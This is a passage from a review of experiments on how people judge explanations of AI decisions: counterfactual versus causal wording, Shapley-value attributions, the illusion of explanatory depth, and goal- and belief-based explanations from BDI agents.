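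Participants first judged 40 people's cases, and after each one they saw the app's answer, worded differently for each of three groups. For a man called John, one group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, another that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the third only that he was over the limit. Participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback, and finally filled in the satisfaction and trust scales by Hoffman and colleagues.

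| Group | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 27.83 | 26.15 | 63.6% |
| Causal | 22.79 | 20.21 | 61.4% |
| Description only | 25.86 | 23.12 | 59.0% |

The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group by 0.76 standard deviations and more trusting by 0.88, both large differences for this kind of research. Its judgements were not significantly more accurate than the causal group's, but they were more accurate than those of people who read only descriptions. That benefit is not dependable. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, and only counterfactuals that gave a range of values did.

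The description group, which received no explanation, had average satisfaction and trust ratings between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. So the experiment shows that people preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, but not that they preferred counterfactuals to no explanation. The causal explanations may have disappointed people because everyone could already see in a table that John had drunk 4 units, and "because he drank 4 units" added only that this was the relevant fact. Warren and colleagues suggest the same reason for the low ratings.

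The counterfactual also contained a second number, which made it more informative than the causal sentence even though both were about the same feature. Someone who reads that 3 units would have been fine learns where the limit lies for a man of John's weight, which the causal sentence leaves out.

### Four further experiments

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the wording of the two kinds of explanation more similar by removing the numbers. In the counterfactual version, a woman called Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units", and in the causal version she was under it "because she drank few units". The wording still doesn't match exactly, because "more" is a comparison while "few" is a judgement that a reader might dispute, especially as the researchers had picked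 people who were close to the limit.

They also added ChemSafe, an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, a subject participants knew nothing about. ChemSafe used the same values and decision logic as SafeLimit but renamed the features. Units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10. Each participant used one app and read one kind of explanation. After each of 16 decisions, they rated their agreement with the statement "This explanation was helpful" from 1 to 5. They then faced 16 new cases with no decisions or explanations.

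The experiments differed in whether the app was right and in what people did with the new cases:

| Experiment | People | App | Task | Rated helpfulness | Agreement with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Right | Predict the app | Counterfactual higher (.11) | No difference |
| 2 | 173 | Right | Decide for oneself | Counterfactual higher, but not significantly (.02) | Counterfactual higher (.03) |
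| 3a | 184 | Wrong | Predict the app | No difference | No difference |
| 3b | 186 | Wrong | Decide for oneself | No significant difference (.02) | No difference |

The figures in brackets are partial eta squared, the share of the variation between people that the kind of explanation accounts for after excluding the effects of the other factors. Psychologists conventionally call .01 small, .06 medium and .14 large.

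In experiment 1, people found counterfactuals more helpful by a similar margin with both apps, so the preference did not depend on knowing the subject. But they predicted the apps' decisions equally well after either kind of explanation (p = .71) and were equally confident. Gyevnar and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as an example of counterfactuals improving prediction. Knowing the subject affected accuracy much more than the type of explanation did. People were right 66% of the time about SafeLimit, the app on the more familiar subject, and 56% of the time about ChemSafe, compared with 50% for guessing.

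Experiment 2 used the same rating task, but the preference for counterfactuals almost disappeared, and the remaining lead could be chance (p = .068). The only planned difference was that people knew from a practice round that they would later make decisions of their own, and it is hard to see why that would make them like counterfactuals less. The true effect may well lie between the two results.

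### Deciding for oneself

For the new cases in experiment 2, participants imagined that the figures described either themselves or a chemical in front of them, and chose whether they would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the answer the app would have given. Celar and Byrne had excluded another 49 people with strong views, for example that nobody should drive after even one drink, because they might have refused every time.

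People who had read counterfactual explanations made more accurate decisions overall than people who had read causal ones. They did better by more than five percentage points on eight of the 16 cases, but worse by more than five on six. They were about 15 points more accurate (the midpoint of the confidence interval) when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less accurate when it was unsafe.

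Celar and Byrne think an explanation is more potent when it mentions the bad outcome. If Elliot is under the limit, only a counterfactual explanation mentions being over it (he would have been over if his stomach had been empty), but if Jarred is over the limit, the causal explanation is the one that mentions being over.

The new cases had no explanations attached, and everyone had already read one kind of explanation for both good and bad outcomes. A simpler reading, then, is that both differences arose because readers of counterfactuals said yes to driving more often, whether they were under or over the limit. Yes was the accurate answer in safe cases and no in unsafe ones. These readers were three or four points more accurate overall because their extra yeses fell more often on the safe cases.

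Celar and Byrne do not discuss this possibility, but their data are public, so someone could check how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from greater boldness. The distinction matters for a drink-driving app because an explanation that makes people bolder could put more drunk drivers on the road.

### When the app was wrong

In experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the app made and changed the explanations to match, so that drinking less might put someone over the limit. This made the app unrealistic, but it gave people a good chance of noticing the errors.

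With SafeLimit they did notice, and they rated its explanations far less helpful than ChemSafe's (partial eta squared was .34 in one experiment and .40 in the other). They predicted SafeLimit's answers correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, because they kept predicting the answers a sensible app would give, even though they had just watched it make 16 mistakes. They were also more confident about SafeLimit than ChemSafe users were about ChemSafe, presumably because they relied on what they knew about alcohol.

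Neither kind of explanation had a reliable advantage in these experiments. This makes sense for SafeLimit, because an explanation that contradicts common knowledge is unhelpful however it is worded. More surprisingly, experiment 3a found no sign of the preference with ChemSafe either. The chemistry was invented, so users had little reason to suspect an error and should have reacted much as users did in experiment 1. They may have had some idea of what long exposure to a chemical does, or the preference may be less robust than experiment 1 suggests.

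### Holding two possibilities in mind

Byrne, who worked on all five of these experiments, has a theory of why counterfactuals might be more helpful. When people hear that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, they at first picture only that situation, though they know there are alternatives. When they hear that he would have been over the limit if his stomach had been empty, they picture both the imaginary situation and the real one from the start. The counterfactual thus gives them a comparison they would otherwise have to make for themselves, but it also gives them more to keep in mind.

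Celar and Byrne cite an eye-tracking experiment by Orenes, Espino and Byrne in which people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both the facts and the alternative, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at the facts. Considering both takes more effort, so people come up with fewer counterfactuals unprompted. Warren and colleagues cite a finding that people who imagined a bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations of it as counterfactual thoughts.

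This is decent evidence about how people understand the sentences, but it doesn't show that the second possibility makes an explanation satisfying. None of the five experiments measured what people pictured or how hard they had to think. If a second possibility makes an explanation more informative, it should have helped people predict the app's decisions in experiment 1, but it didn't. Celar and Byrne suggested that people use counterfactuals mainly to plan their own actions, and ran experiment 2 to test this. The result gives their idea some support, but it could also reflect greater boldness.

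The theory also doesn't account for the results of the description group in the 2022 experiment. "John is over the limit" evokes a single situation, just as a causal explanation does, yet people who read such descriptions were, if anything, more satisfied than those who read causal explanations. The theory can explain why counterfactuals were the most satisfying, but something else must explain why causal explanations were the least satisfying.

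### Being in a hurry and wanting to fix something

If counterfactuals inform more but take more effort, people should like them less when they are short of time. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) report some evidence for this in *From Facts to Foils*. They wrote a program that generates counterfactuals for homes and offices in which fixed rules control the lights, doors and blinds. The program first selects changes that people can make over ones they can't, such as a change in the weather. It then gives priority to changes that are few and recent, disturb little else and undo something unusual.

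In their own example, Alice wants a dark living room and finds the lamp on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m. and another after sunset. The program mentions neither the time nor the sunset in its explanation, which reads, "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." Alice can act on that, but only by leaving the room she wanted to sit in.

Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people they knew six illustrated scenes in which a building did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked three slips of paper, with a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. There was no clear winner overall. Causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but they also came last more often. The preference varied with the situation:

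- Under time pressure, people tended to choose causal explanations.
- When they wanted to change what had happened, or felt a strong need for an explanation, they tended to choose counterfactuals, particularly ones they could act on.
- People who had said beforehand that they liked short explanations and solutions leaned towards counterfactuals, while those who liked long explanations and reasons leaned towards causal ones.

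After the last scene, participants rated the language and the content of each kind of explanation separately. They rated causal explanations much higher on language (4.24 to 2.94) and counterfactuals slightly higher on content (3.65 to 3.53). This fits the idea that counterfactuals are harder to take in, although some of the counterfactuals were clumsy sentences from a template, and better writing might have narrowed the gap in language.

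The study used 17 acquaintances as participants and no significance tests, so the results are only suggestive. Causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes, so the effect of hurry may partly be due to participants not yet being used to counterfactuals. The explanations also differed in content. In one scene the lights were at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual was that connecting a device to the projector would have raised the lights to 100%. Only the counterfactual told people how to get more light. In another scene the causal explanation was "The speaker remains off because no rule was executed", which would satisfy very few people. In cases like these, people might prefer counterfactuals simply because they give more useful information.

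A larger study also suggests that people judge counterfactuals by whether they could use them. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others for careless answers. One example concerned a divorced woman of 31 with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week. To earn more than average, it said, she would have to get a bachelor's degree. People rated their satisfaction with each counterfactual and seven of its other qualities, nearly all from 1 to 6. Domnich and colleagues then used a regression to see which qualities went with satisfaction:

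| Quality | Change in satisfaction for one extra point |
|---|---|
| Trust (the change would bring the promised result) | +.36 |
| Feasibility (the person could realistically make the change) | +.36 |
| Completeness | +.17 |
| Complexity | +.08 |
| Consistency | +.07 |
| Fairness | +.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −.07 |

Together the seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five accounted for 58%, and completeness became the best predictor. The qualities overlap so much that understandability predicts little once the others are in the model, so its small negative figure doesn't mean that people prefer confusing explanations.

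The overlap also weakens the main finding. Each participant gave all the ratings, and those who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly for feasibility, consistency and trust together. The study included no causal explanations, so it can't show that feasibility is a reason to prefer counterfactuals to them. It does show what separates counterfactuals that people like from those they don't, and it suggests that the loan applicant would prefer "ask for £12,000" to "have ten years in your job".

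"Trust" in this study means believing that the change would work in the world, whereas a counterfactual from Wachter and colleagues' method describes only the model. The difference hardly matters for a loan, where the model's score determines the outcome, but it does for a program that predicts salaries. People who earn a lot tend to wear expensive clothes, so such a program might predict a higher salary for someone who bought some, though the clothes would not raise her pay. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), people who read counterfactuals about a salary program tended to give higher estimates of what acting on a feature would achieve than people who had not. The exceptions were education and line of work, which people already believed to affect pay. People can therefore trust a counterfactual, and find it satisfying,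 because they mistake a fact about the program for advice.

### Why driving might be different

People liked counterfactuals more than causal explanations for SafeLimit, a drink-driving app, but less than mechanistic explanations for a car. Usefulness can't account for this difference, though it is the only candidate reason with much evidence behind it. Trapp and colleagues and Domnich and colleagues both found signs that it matters, and a loan applicant can use a counterfactual in a way that someone watching an animated car can't. But the people who tested SafeLimit were reading about strangers who had already been drinking, and some of the counterfactuals in the 2022 experiment concerned the stranger's weight or sex. They had no more use for the answer than the people who watched the car, and they still preferred counterfactuals. When Celar and Byrne gave people their own decisions to make,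 the preference got weaker.

Wording may better explain why the results for the drink-driving app and the car differ. For the app, researchers wrote pairs of sentences about the same fact. For the car, volunteers used their own words, and the counterfactual prompt did not ask them for an explanation. Omeiza's captions for a driverless car are slight evidence against this, because he wrote them himself and people still rated "what if" below "why". However, his "what if" captions contained less information. No one seems to have asked people to rate a matched pair for a car, such as "it stopped because there were pedestrians" and "had there been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped". The experiment would be cheap because the videos already exist.

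Two sentences with matched wording can still differ in how informative they are. SafeLimit's users could already see all five facts about John, so "because he drank 4 units" partly repeated what they knew, whereas the counterfactual told them how close he was to the limit. A car that stops for pedestrians isn't close to any limit that a viewer cares about, so the counterfactual adds almost nothing to the "because". If this is the reason, people should also like a counterfactual about a car when it reveals a threshold, as in "had the gap been one second longer, it would have pulled out", but that is also untested.

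The experiments also differed in what people could compare. Each SafeLimit user saw only one kind of explanation. One group gave higher ratings than another, but nobody chose a counterfactual over a causal explanation. The people who rated the car's explanations saw all the kinds mixed together. Trapp and colleagues' participants saw both kinds side by side and showed no overall preference, which hints that the counterfactual's advantage may shrink when people can see the alternative.

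Gyevnar and colleagues favour another reason, that people think of a car as an agent. SafeLimit applies a formula once and gives one of two answers, whereas a car keeps acting, responds to others and seems to be trying to get somewhere. People may therefore want to hear what the car was trying to do, which a counterfactual that only removes a cause leaves out. But a mechanistic explanation can leave this out too, and the mechanistic prompt still did as well as the teleological one, perhaps because many volunteers mentioned a purpose anyway.

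Their experiment could not test the idea directly, because it varied whether the writers thought a person or a computer was driving, and both are agents. A proper test would give people the same pairs of sentences about a program that classifies and about a machine that acts. The smart buildings in Trapp and colleagues' study fall somewhere between the two, since they act but only by following fixed rules, and preferences there were mixed.

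## How satisfying are accounts of a machine's inner workings?

Most of the mechanistic explanations in the experiments so far concern things outside the machine, such as pedestrians or units of alcohol. People might find an account of the machine's inner workings less satisfying because unfamiliar parts remind them how little they know, or more satisfying because technical detail sounds scientific. Psychologists have found both effects, but mostly with explanations of household devices and brain research. The studies of AI users are small, and nearly all of them test feature attributions, which reveal less about a model's inner workings than they seem to.

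### What a user might receive

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied attributions based on Shapley values because practitioners use them widely. Shapley values assign each feature a share of the difference between the model's prediction for a single case and its average prediction.

Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk that a borrower will default from two facts: whether she has missed a payment before, and whether she wants a large loan. The four possible kinds of borrower are equally common, and the model gives them these invented risks:

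| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 60% |

The average risk is 25%. A borrower who has missed a payment and wants a large loan has a risk of 60%, so there are 35 points to divide between those two features. The calculation adds the features one at a time, and each feature's contribution is the change in the average. People who have missed a payment have an average risk of 40%, so the missed payment contributes 15 points if it is added first, and the large loan then contributes 20. In the opposite order, the large loan raises the average to 35%, contributing 10 points, and the missed payment contributes the other 25. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 20 points for the missed payment and 15 for the large loan.

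| Order | Missed payment adds | Large loan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 15 | 20 |
| Large loan first | 25 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 |

With ten features there would be 3,628,800 orders, so programs such as SHAP, the most popular package, use shortcuts and estimates.

The borrower would probably see a bar chart with +20 for the missed payment and +15 for the loan. The bars add up correctly, but they don't show that the two features raise her risk mainly in combination. She might subtract 15 and expect a smaller loan to reduce her risk to 45%, when the model's estimate would be 20%. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports that people made this kind of mistake, wrongly thinking that Shapley explanations told them enough to change an outcome.

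A rule would show the combination: "If a borrower has missed a payment and wants a large loan, the risk is high." But a realistic model might need dozens of rules, and people don't enjoy long lists of them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations, with more ideas and repeated variables, made people slower and less satisfied.

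Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, set a higher standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model, as only a clue. For a mechanistic explanation, the book requires researchers to identify variables inside the network, use them to predict what the network will do, and test the predictions by changing those variables.

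Finding the variables is hard because a network seems to store more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the network's activity into features that are easier to interpret. *Explainability in Practice* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a language model. When researchers amplified it, the model's output changed predictably.

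For a driverless car, such an explanation might read, "A feature that responds to people near a kerb was strongly active, and the car does not brake when engineers switch that feature off." This would be better evidence of what happened inside the network than a bar chart. However, people name the features, and a name can suggest a neater concept than the one the network uses.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

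Most people would say that they understand how a refrigerator works, but few could explain it step by step. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, uses this example to introduce a bias that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
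2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that scientists may not be so different. So people can feel satisfied with a very shallow account of a machine.

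One proposed cause is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Everyday language encourages the mistake. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) point out that someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an account of radio waves. They also cite an experiment in which people felt they understood a political policy less after trying to explain how it worked, but not after listing reasons for it.

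Confusing a thing's function with its mechanism can't be the whole cause of the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it with earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference was only marginally significant, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion was a "small factor".

Zemla and Corral tested the idea more directly by asking 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a ballpoint pen. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it dismantled or opened up. Those who saw the parts rated their understanding more than a point lower, and their ratings were lower for 40 of the 41 devices. The exception was a spray bottle, which got almost the same rating either way.

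People who see a dozen parts they can't name in a picture have good reason to lower their rating, even if they had not confused function with mechanism. So Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. One group judged true-or-false statements about functions, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. The statements were unrelated to the 41 devices, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. A control group only rated the devices.

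| Experiment | Group | Rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Whole device | 5.37 |
| Pictures | Parts | 4.22 |
| Statements | Functions | 5.10 |
| Statements | Mechanisms | 4.84 |
| Statements | None | 5.11 |

Thinking about mechanisms lowered the ratings again, but only by about a quarter of a point, which suggests that most of the drop in the picture experiment came from seeing unfamiliar parts. The group that thought about functions gave almost the same ratings as the control group, perhaps because people think about function by default. Zemla and Corral are rightly cautious about this explanation, since it rests on finding no difference between the two groups.

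Even the quarter-point drop might have a simpler cause. The statements about mechanisms were harder, so they could have lowered people's confidence in general. Zemla and Corral reply that the devices with larger drops in one experiment tended to have larger drops in the other (a correlation of .32), which suggests that people were reconsidering the devices themselves.

But trying to explain one thing can lower people's confidence that they understand other things. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. In the wider series of experiments, trying to explain how a zip works made people say they knew less about how snow forms.

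These results matter for explanations of AI because the first item on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale is about whether people understand how the system works. An explanation that shows them unfamiliar components could lower their score on that item even if it taught them something. However, nobody in Zemla and Corral's experiments received an explanation. A dismantled pen shows the parts but not how they affect each other, so the closest equivalent in AI is a diagram of a network's layers or a page of raw numbers.

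### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail has a different effect when it is part of a finished explanation. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation that gave a reason for the finding or a bad one that just restated it. Half of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience, such as a claim that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits.

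The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not experts' ratings. Experts found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, whose education ranged from no high-school diploma to a senior post in neuroscience. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, Väth and colleagues found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They also cite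 a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among lay people. Neuroscience affected people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it affected jury verdicts or how convincing people found an explanation.

The appeal isn't universal, though. Over 14 years, Väth and colleagues also gave 887 biology and biochemistry students one of four explanations of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to assume that others know what they know. The students rated their satisfaction from −2 to 2:

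| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating by about half a point and barely raised the bad one's. This result comes from a single example, and the choice of example can matter a lot. In the online experiment, ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings being explained as between good and bad explanations.

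Brain images don't seem to cause the effect. In an experiment reported in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings, but adding a brain image made no further difference. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined ten of their own experiments with an earlier one and found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article's conclusions.

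Words about a lower level of detail may matter more. Väth and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations with this kind of detail in several sciences, not just psychology. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that add a label for a phenomenon, even though the label explains nothing. A label could make an account of a neural network more satisfying in the same way. "The car stopped because its pedestrian-yielding feature became active" sounds informative, but without more detail it means little more than that something inside the car made it stop for pedestrians.

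It is less clear whether people extend this goodwill to machines. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program recommended healthy choices, and empty explanations increased trust in it as much as real ones did. But in another experiment they cite, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

### When detail impresses and when it exposes ignorance

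People judged different things in the two lines of research. Participants in the neuroscience experiments rated someone else's explanation, which was complete and came from an apparently knowledgeable source, and they did not have to use it. Zemla and Corral's participants rated their own understanding, and those who saw the parts had to work out the connections between them. Technical detail therefore seems likely to impress people who only have to read it, but to make them notice what they do not understand when they have to use it.

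Chromik and colleagues found some evidence that people overestimate how well they understand an AI model. They had 40 supervised participants, and then 107 online workers, act as private lenders on a fictional platform. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed to the prediction (its Shapley value). The predictions came from a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

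Chromik and colleagues had expected this because seeing what each feature did in a few cases can give people the impression that they know how the model decides every case. In the invented lending model, someone who sees +15 beside one large loan may expect every large loan to add 15 points, but a large loan adds nothing to the risk for a borrower with no missed payments. But Meyers and colleagues found that a failed explanation can lower people's confidence in unrelated knowledge, so some of the fall may have had little to do with Shapley values.

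Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by adding irrelevant technical detail to an explanation of an AI decision and asking half the readers to explain the decision back before they rate the explanation. If the detail appeals only to people who don't have to use it, it should raise ratings less in that half.

### How lay people and experts rate attributions

In recent user studies, people new to machine learning generally like feature attributions, while machine-learning experts want more depth. Experts in other fields vary in their responses, and some ignore the attributions.

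In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to try a no-code program for building models. The program offered a SHAP chart for individual predictions, a ranking of features by how much the model's performance fell when their values were shuffled, and a graph of how the prediction changed with one feature. Participants then filled in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

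Novices gave higher ratings overall than experts, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = .082). Experts were more critical of the explanations' completeness and amount of detail. Each person rated the explanations as a whole, so the ratings don't show which chart they liked.

Higher ratings from novices are not evidence that they learned more. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that people new to AI gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to have "illusory satisfaction". An expert who calls a SHAP chart incomplete may know what it leaves out, such as how two features combine.

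Plain language helps lay people more than specialists. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people and doctors rated how understandable they found SHAP charts alone, with a general explanation in words, and with one tailored to the context. Lay people's ratings rose with each addition. Doctors saw little difference between the general and tailored text, because they could interpret the charts using their medical knowledge, and they preferred short explanations.

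Some specialists struggle to understand accounts of a machine's inner workings. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should look like under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some called a SHAP plot "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought it might mislead people. But some thought it could help a customer contest a decision by showing where to ask further questions.

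Process-control experts reacted similarly in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026). They consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on what the SHAP values meant. The experts preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and speeds given as a percentage of the maximum rather than in raw units. The researchers removed the SHAP values and put a one-sentence recommendation at the top.

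Specialists in sleep medicine wanted more detail than the process-control experts did. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their enjoyment at 9.0 with a transparent system and 7.0 with one that gave no explanation. Six of them preferred a medium level of detail, two preferred a high level, and none chose "brief". They may have wanted more because they had to check the program's marks against a recording, while the process-control experts wanted to know which settings to change, but with only eight people this is a guess.

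The features an attribution highlights may matter more than the method used to produce it. For *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software-engineering researchers compared SHAP with LIME, another popular attribution method. LIME scored slightly higher on confidence (3.70 to 3.50), while SHAP scored higher on informativeness. The researchers said that how useful they found either method often depended on whether the highlighted features were relevant.

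Machine-learning specialists are the most likely to want an explanation of a system's inner workings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 36 people using a program that builds models automatically. The machine-learning experts examined the sequence of steps the program had built and the intermediate results. The others preferred a simpler model that approximated the whole system. Intermediate results are useful to people who build or repair a system, but not to most passengers or borrowers.

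### The missing comparison with purposes

None of these studies seems to have asked people to choose between an attribution and a purpose. The table of recent user studies in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists mostly LIME, SHAP and similar methods. One likely reason is that researchers developed these methods for classifiers, while purposes are easier to give for a machine that acts. "The model refused your loan to avoid a default" states a purpose, but it would apply to almost every refusal.

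An early experiment with robots, *Rationalization* (2017), comes closer. People found a robot that gave human-like reasons for its actions more satisfying than one that only announced its actions. One participant said the reasons let them "get into" the robot's mind. But the other robot gave no account of its inner workings, and a participant complained that it "explained almost nothing". The result shows that people prefer reasons to bare descriptions, which are much easier to improve on than an account of inner workings would be.

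Hardly anyone, then, has tested the most important comparison here, between explaining a decision by its purpose and explaining it by the machine's inner workings. For example, passengers who have just watched a car stop could read either "it stopped to let the pedestrians cross" or "its software classed two shapes as pedestrians and scored braking above driving on". Zemla and Corral's results suggest that the purpose might give a stronger feeling of understanding, while the neuroscience experiments suggest that people without expertise might find the technical account more satisfying. An average satisfaction score could hide both effects.

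A single pair of sentences would not settle the matter. Lombrozo and Gwynne warn against reading much into a simple preference for mechanistic or functional explanations, because nobody can write one of each that match in every other respect. In this pair, the technical account is longer and includes a choice between braking and driving on, while the purpose-based one includes what happened to the pedestrians. A convincing test would need many pairs that vary length, difficulty and the amount of new information separately.

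## Do people want an artificial agent to state its goals, its beliefs or its choice between options?

What people want an agent to state depends mostly on what they already know. Stating the goal helps people who can't tell what the agent is trying to do. When they know the goal and an action still surprises them, the goal alone is almost useless, and they want to know what fact led to the action or why the agent didn't choose the option they expected. No single experiment shows all of this, and the main ones seem at first to contradict each other.

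Much of the evidence concerns *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions using explicitly stored beliefs, goals and plans. They suit this question better than neural networks because an explanation that states a goal, a belief or a choice between options can be taken directly from what the program stores.

### How a program turns goals and plans into an explanation

The programmer of a BDI agent writes a library of plans, each with a condition for using it. The plans form a *goal-plan tree*, with the agent's overall goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require every step beneath them, while others require the agent to choose one of several options.

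Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, explained such choices with the example of an agent that wants coffee. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the same agent, which has three options:

| Option | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (free, poor coffee) | A staff card is available | Get its own card or a colleague's, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
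| Ann's office (free, decent coffee) | Ann is in | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee |
| Shop (good, expensive coffee) | It has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Ann is out. The agent has money and its own card, and it could also borrow a colleague's card. It gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. A user asks, "Why did you get your own card?" To answer, the program starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of factor:

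- **Goals.** It takes each goal above the action, except those that only offer a choice of options. "I wanted kitchen coffee" stays, while the less informative "I wanted coffee" goes.
- **Beliefs.** It takes the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. It leaves out anything the agent's own earlier actions brought about, such as being at the shop after walking there.
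- **Preferences**, which Winikoff calls "valuings". If the agent could freely have taken another option, it must have preferred the one it took.

This produces six factors for the card. The last column shows which remain if the user asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Factor | Kind | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal | No |
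| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No |

The agent could have got coffee from the kitchen with either card, so its goal can't explain why it chose one over the other. The program traces both actions up the tree to the point where their paths meet, which here is the choice of card. It keeps that choice and everything below it on the branch the agent took, and drops the rest.

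How much shorter the answer gets depends on the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. By the same rules, "instead of going to the shop?" would return all six factors, because the kitchen and the shop are separate options at the top of the tree. The filter is imperfect, since one of those factors would be that Ann was out, which is irrelevant to preferring the kitchen to the shop. If the user names no alternative, the program combines its answers for every plausible one, which also gives six factors for the card.

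Contrastive answers leave out more of the full explanation as trees get bigger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that the median contrastive answer stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten factors.

A stated goal is a teleological explanation, and a stated belief is a mechanistic one. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a belief describes the agent's surroundings, but it is also data in memory that the program used to select the action. A stated belief is therefore one of the few accounts of a machine's inner workings that an ordinary user can understand without help. A stated preference differs from both because it compares the chosen option with a rejected one.

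### Goals against beliefs

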